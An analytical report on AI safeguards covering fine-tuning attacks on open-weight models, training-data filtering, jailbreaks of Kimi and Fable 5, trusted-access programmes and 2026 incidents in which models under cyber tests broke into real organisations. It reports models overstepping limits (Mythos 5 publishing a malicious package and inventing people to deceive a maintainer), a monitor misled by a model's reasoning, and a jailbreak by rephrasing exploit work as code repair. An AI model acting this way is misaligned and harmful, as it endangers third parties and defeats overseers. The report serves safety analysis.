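Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

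They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises, to make it as capable as possible in both areas.

OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which had not received the same web-browsing training for biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But on four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The conclusion that gpt-oss was less capable than o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's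 own tests.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the exercises, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but the same number on a live network would probably attract attention.

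OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained these models for harm, so comparing them with the retrained gpt-oss probably overstated how much danger its release would add. But they used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

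OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area even after this training, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the model, partly because it would add little to what existing open models could do.

That argument could justify a long series of releases that together add a great deal. If each new open model scored 3 points higher than the best one before it, every developer could call its own contribution small, but ten releases would raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of danger. They also expect that even small open models might eventually reach High.

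Few developers test an open-weight model by deliberately training it for harm before release. Casper and colleagues, who mainly surveyed models from 2025, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this. Reports on earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated potential harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. That measure is of limited use because anyone can change the model after release.

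### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving had no clear effect, perhaps because a model can still learn virology from half as many papers. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as would be expected from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

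O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They searched every training document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

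The filtered models knew much less about the subject. On a version of the test without answer choices to compare, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. (Each step adjusts the weights slightly after processing a batch of examples.) The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, whereas defences added after a model has learned the material usually fail within several hundred steps.

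O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models did not regain the dangerous knowledge, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful subjects.

The models trained on filtered data showed no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. However, these were small research models that answered short test questions, and the strict filter removed many harmless documents. The results don't establish how much filtering would impair a large model that scientists use for difficult work.

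The resistance was impressive compared with earlier methods, but an attack of 10,000 training steps is modest. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out about 47 billion tokens, over 150 times as much text as the attack put back. Much of what the filter removed was harmless, so the attack text was more concentrated, but an attacker with more of such text could train for longer. Collecting that text might then be the main obstacle, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

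The people who developed these models also designed the attacks on them. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while other researchers usually break the same kinds of defence within several hundred training steps. Independent attacks on the filtered models would therefore be more informative than running the same test for longer.

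Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made these models much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

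O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model gives limited uplift, because someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is a good argument when the user needs one fact from an abstract, but it is weaker when they need a model to choose among hundreds of papers, explain them and notice where they disagree. A model without background knowledge might do this badly, as a novice would, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly with large models.

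Filtering has worked best when researchers removed a broad area of science from the training data, and less well against simple tendencies such as producing insults. It may be hardest to use in cybersecurity, where attack and defence need the same knowledge.

### Newer defences and the attacks on them

Most research on tamper resistance tries to make refusals hard to remove from a finished model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including retraining on harmless data. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability.

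The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1, based on how willingly, specifically and convincingly a model answered. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Retraining on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a business could damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own work. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller experiments with models of 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

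Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. Two defences reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and an attack still restored most of the harmfulness. Four others changed average harmfulness by 0.04 or less on two of the models. The last, TAR, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

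Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, after the researchers tuned its settings, cut one model's harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might prevent some accidental damage, but none withstood the full attack. Hossain and colleagues didn't test models with filtered training data, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. They also measured how convincing the answers were, so their results don't show that the instructions would work.

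Attackers may not need to retrain a defended model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports that well-known methods involving no further training raised attack success on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences had concentrated on stopping a model from learning harmful behaviour, although it already had much of the relevant knowledge. Kuo and colleagues propose a new defence that trains the model to resist one of these methods. Earlier defences also looked strong against the attacks their developers had in mind, so this one needs testing by people looking for other ways around it.

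### Warnings about Kimi

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot first offered it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American AI testing bodies examined its cybersecurity abilities. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights as promised. The eleven days between the service's launch and the planned release of the weights left little time to fix anything the testers found.

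Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, also found in July that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models' answers covered biological weapons and assassinations, and included unprompted suggestions on other dangerous subjects. Mindgard did not show that the answers would work. It also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on computers connected to the model and launch attacks from them.

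Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which relays a BBC report, says Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, without the essential details of the method. It says Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked for comment. Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that Moonshot was conducting an internal review.

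Moonshot also told Mindgard that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests, which may well be true. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that a newer Kimi model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With the same short piece of text used for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%. Moonshot's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone is trying to get past its safeguards.

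### How much time closed models buy

Safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability away from attackers only until an open model has the same ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts open models about four months behind closed ones on its index of general capabilities. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, they trail by four to seven months. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of six to twelve months, but the newer estimates may be lower partly because they measure different things.

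OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity stays the same, an open model could match its cybersecurity skills between January and April 2027. This is only a projection from an average, and some skills may take longer to spread.

Kimi K3 trails the leading American models by much more on some cyber tasks than on others. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The gap was wider on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, where K3 never managed to run code of its choosing and the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers could run only some of their evaluations on K3, so their overall estimate of its ability was less certain.

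The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is a fair test of ability but a poor guide to which model a criminal would find more useful. Someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may do better with a weaker open model that never refuses. Attackers can also combine open and closed models, so an open model may become dangerous before it can match a closed one on its own.

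A few months can still give defenders time to fix security holes, if people install the fixes. Four months helps much less in biology, because developing a vaccine or changing how laboratories screen their orders usually takes longer.

The size of the largest open models provides some further protection. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, even stored compactly at half a byte each, would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could add its own classifiers and monitoring. But a criminal could look for a host without these safeguards, and a well-funded group could rent the chips and run the model itself.

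### Openness and irreversible release

Open weights have large benefits. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that they let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few developers, and allow people to use a model without sending their data to another company. A hospital investigating a break-in to its network might need that privacy. It could also use an open model to examine malicious software, which a closed model might refuse to do. In TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada yeni skandal*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says that open models could fall into the wrong hands but can also be used for cyber defence.

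Safety research also depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues needed open models to run their tests. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, so other researchers can check their filtering results. Researchers who study a closed model usually depend on its developer for access.

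Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that most ideas about AI policy and safety depend on control, which the spread of capable open models weakens. Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits from this argument, but critics can accept the point about control and still object to a few companies holding that control. The two sides disagree partly about whether misuse by many people or concentrated power in a few companies is the greater danger, which tests of safeguards can't settle.

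Delaying a model's release by six months means giving up six months of benefits, but a developer that publishes the weights too early can't take them back. Waiting is therefore worth more when the possible harm is severe and the developer is likely to learn something in the meantime, and less if a rival has already published an equally capable model. The case for release is strong when two conditions hold, neither of which refusal rates alone can establish: the model adds little to existing abilities even after its developer has trained it for harm, and those abilities remain well below a dangerous level.

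Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, starting with limited access so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before they publish the weights. Measures outside the model can also help after release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone making a biological weapon might need. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing which model, if any, the customer used.

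## Restricted releases and tests run without full safeguards

With trusted access, a developer chooses who gets a model's restricted abilities and can later withdraw their access, which is impossible once the model's weights have been released to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity, where a filter that stops attackers also stops many defenders. Outside testers also get models with fewer safeguards, to measure what the models can do. In 2026, models in several of these tests broke into the systems of real organisations, although the testers had only asked them to attack simulated ones.

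### Two programmes for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to scan and secure their own systems and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic then began adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its conditions. The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install a repair.

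OpenAI's Daybreak programme accepts individuals as well as organisations. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests in the public version. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on requests for advanced help, such as developing exploits or getting around login systems.

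| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, outer safeguards removed | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol itself still refused nearly all of them. The large increase came from training a separate model to refuse less. Blue is more useful for less sensitive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malicious software.

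The table measures how often a model does what the user asks, so it is weak evidence of skill. In OpenAI's tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI placed both models below Critical. Someone who broke into a Daybreak Red account would therefore mainly gain a more cooperative model, not a much more capable one.

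OpenAI controls access by verifying identities, monitoring use, restricting what customers may do and making them sign legal statements. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device, to log in. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what data the monitoring collects or how long the company keeps it.

Logging is sensitive for security firms because their prompts may describe holes that their clients haven't fixed yet. Anthropic has tried to address this kind of concern for business customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, which normally means that the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. An automated monitor can still flag misuse, but investigators would have less to examine if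 they discovered abuse months later.

### Where the risk moves

An attacker who can't get past the public safeguards may find it easier to obtain an approved account. Identity checks establish who applied, but not who uses the account later. A hardware key stops someone who has only a stolen password, but not an approved employee who misuses the model or shares access. Legal statements make it easier to punish abuse afterwards. Criminals had already used stolen API keys to reach Claude, hiding behind legitimate customers' accounts.

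The risk also grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic's expansion in June was roughly from 50 to 200. A company can reduce the risk by choosing partners with better security, but admitting only the best-protected organisations leaves out many of those that most need help.

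Unauthorised users can also gain access through a developer's suppliers. On 22 April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

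Anthropic confirmed the investigation but did not confirm how anyone had gained access. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group claimed to have reached the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing (Tech Brew, 2026). If both claims are true, even perfect vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented the leak, because the weak point was a contractor.

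### Tests that reached real systems

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester gives a model a fictional target and asks it to break in and find a hidden piece of data. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models had gone beyond the simulated targets in four sets of tests.

| Test | Was internet access intended? | How the models got it | Disclosed |
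|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | No | They exploited an unknown software flaw | 21 July |
| Claude in tests by Irregular, a security company | No | A configuration error left the connection open | 30 July |
| OpenAI models in tests by Irregular | No | A configuration error left the connection open | 4 August |
| AISI's tests | Yes | AISI provided it | 4 August |

Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own tests and reached Hugging Face's production systems. It was the only one of the four cases in which models had to defeat a technical barrier to reach the internet. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's report that an internal team noticed a warning sign in late May, unauthorised communication among the models, but did not escalate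 it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of the public Claude Fable 5, published a malicious package on a public Python package registry. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

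Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but companies run these tests so often that even a failure this rare will recur. The search had also missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

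An OpenAI model made much the same mistake as Opus 4.7 in Irregular's environment. It attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's and found and used credentials to operate the site, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both relied on Irregular for outside testing, so weaknesses in Irregular's setup exposed both companies.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that several attempts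 came close to succeeding.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor measure of how each model would behave alone, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and reusable accounts in public, where later agents found them, and Sol used a credential that another company's agent had exposed.

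The test's design also contributed. AISI had written some task prompts incorrectly, which made it appear to the agent that it could succeed only by going outside the intended task. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

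The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. Developers can gain from a reputation for powerful models, but AISI doesn't sell any, and it published the account most damaging to its own testing. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, also confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions broke its rules.

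### Containment as the only barrier

No malicious user took part in these incidents. The testers had permission to use the models, and they or the developers had deliberately turned off safeguards meant for the public. That left containment, the measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside its test. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. When the environment was misconfigured, no other technical barrier kept Claude off the internet.

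Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive in April, but acknowledges that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. By Anthropic's account, the drive included transferring 150 product engineers to security, and most teams had met their goals by early summer, before the company discovered the breaches. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the transfer as a new step in the company's August response.

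Detection was slow as well. AISI contained its incident within an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI discovered it through general security monitoring because it was not monitoring the tests themselves. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, and two of the organisations that Claude had entered did not know until Anthropic told them. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have found the breaches. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time, when it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

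The models' own judgement could have been another barrier. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access. It has since revised that view and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

Its researchers restarted the models from partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof that the systems were real.

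In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, and the models took them only after correctly concluding that something in the scenario was fake. The results suggest that newer models behave better, but they don't show how often a model would take such actions in normal use.

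### Would the public safeguards have helped?

Anthropic told Casar that its public safeguards would have prevented the first three incidents it disclosed. He replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic later published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of running several safeguards on the recorded runs.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 actions flagged | Opus 4.7 actions flagged | Internal model actions flagged |
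|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's automatic check on risky actions | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Some; no rate published |

A single flag from the public classifiers would have ended the session, so Anthropic's claim is plausible. But the classifiers also reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the model had done anything, so they would have stopped the test as well as the breach. This is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

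The monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions and their results, without its reasoning, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. A model's reasoning can reveal more about its aims, but mistakes or excuses in that reasoning can also mislead the monitor.

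### Testing without safeguards

Testers have good reason to switch off classifiers, because a low score with them on could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that a classifier blocked it. The gap between scores with and without classifiers can be large, as it was in OpenAI's CyberGym tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that saw only the score with classifiers on would badly underestimate what someone with a better jailbreak could do, and might choose safeguards that were too weak.

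This argument justifies turning off the classifiers, but not leaving the rest of the test uncontrolled. A tester can let a model attack a simulated bank while blocking every connection to a real one. Live monitoring can also end a run if the model leaves the permitted area, without interfering with the attack the tester wants to measure.

The case for open internet access is weaker but has some merit. AISI provided it so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. A test without internet access might underestimate the agents. Testers could copy common tools into the environment beforehand, though they would have to guess what the model might need. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that it can do much of its work without open access. AISI acknowledges that it did not reassess the risk quickly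 enough as models improved.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In October AISI published an update on its security changes and described the work that remained. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI planned for it to review the July runs too.

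Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for them. It now asks testers to block internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear rule even if someone configures the network wrongly. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to think that what it finds is simulated.

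Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the recorded incidents, but it built them to catch those failures, so their performance on unfamiliar ones would be better evidence.

Nolan (2026) reports that both companies also paused some training, Anthropic for several weeks on unreleased models and OpenAI for two weeks. OpenAI promised to review how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how outside testers isolate and monitor its models.

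The same problem can affect trusted access. Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so the model could attack someone else's system during an authorised security check, and identity checks can't prevent that because it could happen even to an honest, carefully vetted customer. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep such work away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and strongly encourages those who use its coding tool to turn on automatic review of risky actions. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing rules for partners using Mythos 5.

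## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the cost of blocking too much

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was released to the public with much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted access to both because researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic shut the models off worldwide. Before Fable's return, Anthropic added a classifier that also blocks more legitimate programming work.

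### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter didn't explain the national security concern in any detail, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

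The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the service, so it cut off Americans as well. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
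| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In the passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he mentioned alignment across the government and American leadership in AI, but not the bypass.

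### A bypass that weaker models could match

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could already get from other models everything the bypass gave them.

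Anthropic argued on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak like this should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. Testers, some working with the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI later found none either, using fixed attacks.

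Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the bypass minor and the government's response outsized, though it acknowledges knowing little about the specifics. It reports that the researchers simply rephrased a security exercise as a request to fix code.

However, Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, not that the bypass would fail on harder ones. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. The most informative test would be to use the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes all concern the flaws in the report.

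The government therefore had some reason to worry, because a simple rewording had bypassed what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards ever. Officials may also have been thinking of Mythos's reputation. Techzine quotes a claim that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had used the model to break into classified systems in hours instead of weeks. Neither concern explains why the government sent a worldwide order without technical details. Their absence made it harder for Anthropic to fix the problem or dispute it.

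Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and the task as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its 30 June post added the exploit demonstration. Anthropic lists finding simple flaws among the activities that worry it less. But its list of what Fable's classifiers should block, published in July, includes exploit development, which seems to cover writing code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still classed the whole bypass as minor.

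The description of Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Amazon had mixed interests, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was a partner in Project Glasswing, but also develops competing models.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He called the administration's approach chaotic and unpredictable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Techzine thought the episode had also frightened OpenAI into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

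### How a safety margin works

A classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes lets harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately has it block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request is less likely to get through when the classifier slightly underestimates the danger.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. A perfect classifier would give every harmful request at least 70, but the real one can be wrong by up to 20 points. With a threshold of 70, a harmful request that should score 75 might score 55 and get through. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch every harmful request, but it would also block many harmless ones that score between 50 and 70.

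The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 25 points and the classifier makes no other mistakes, a threshold of 70 would let through requests that should score anything below 95, while a threshold of 50 would let through only those that should score below 75. With the lower threshold, the attacker would get borderline help but not the most dangerous kind. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June was minor in this way.

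Its July post divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, data theft | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
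| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malicious software | Allow |

Legitimate professionals lose access for different reasons. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its network. Someone scanning a public system may be blocked because the request falls within the safety margin. The classifier can also block a programmer's debugging request by mistake. Anthropic can reduce such mistakes by making the classifier more accurate, but that won't help the penetration tester, who needs a way to prove that the client has agreed.

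Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, but still expected the blocks to frustrate users. By 12 June, many had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The requirement burdens even customers whose requests never trigger a classifier, such as security firms that handle clients' confidential data.

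### A repair that flags ordinary coding

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the suspension is harder to justify.

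The 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is a reason not to assume the repair would stop a new variation equally well.

The repair also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Anthropic lists debugging as work that the classifiers should allow, but the bypass disguised the search for vulnerabilities as debugging. Most of the extra blocks will affect legitimate programmers because they vastly outnumber attackers. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security.

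When Fable 5's safeguards block a programmer's request, the system notifies the programmer and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which answers it. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration, so for those flaws, blocking Fable 5 would keep little from an attacker.

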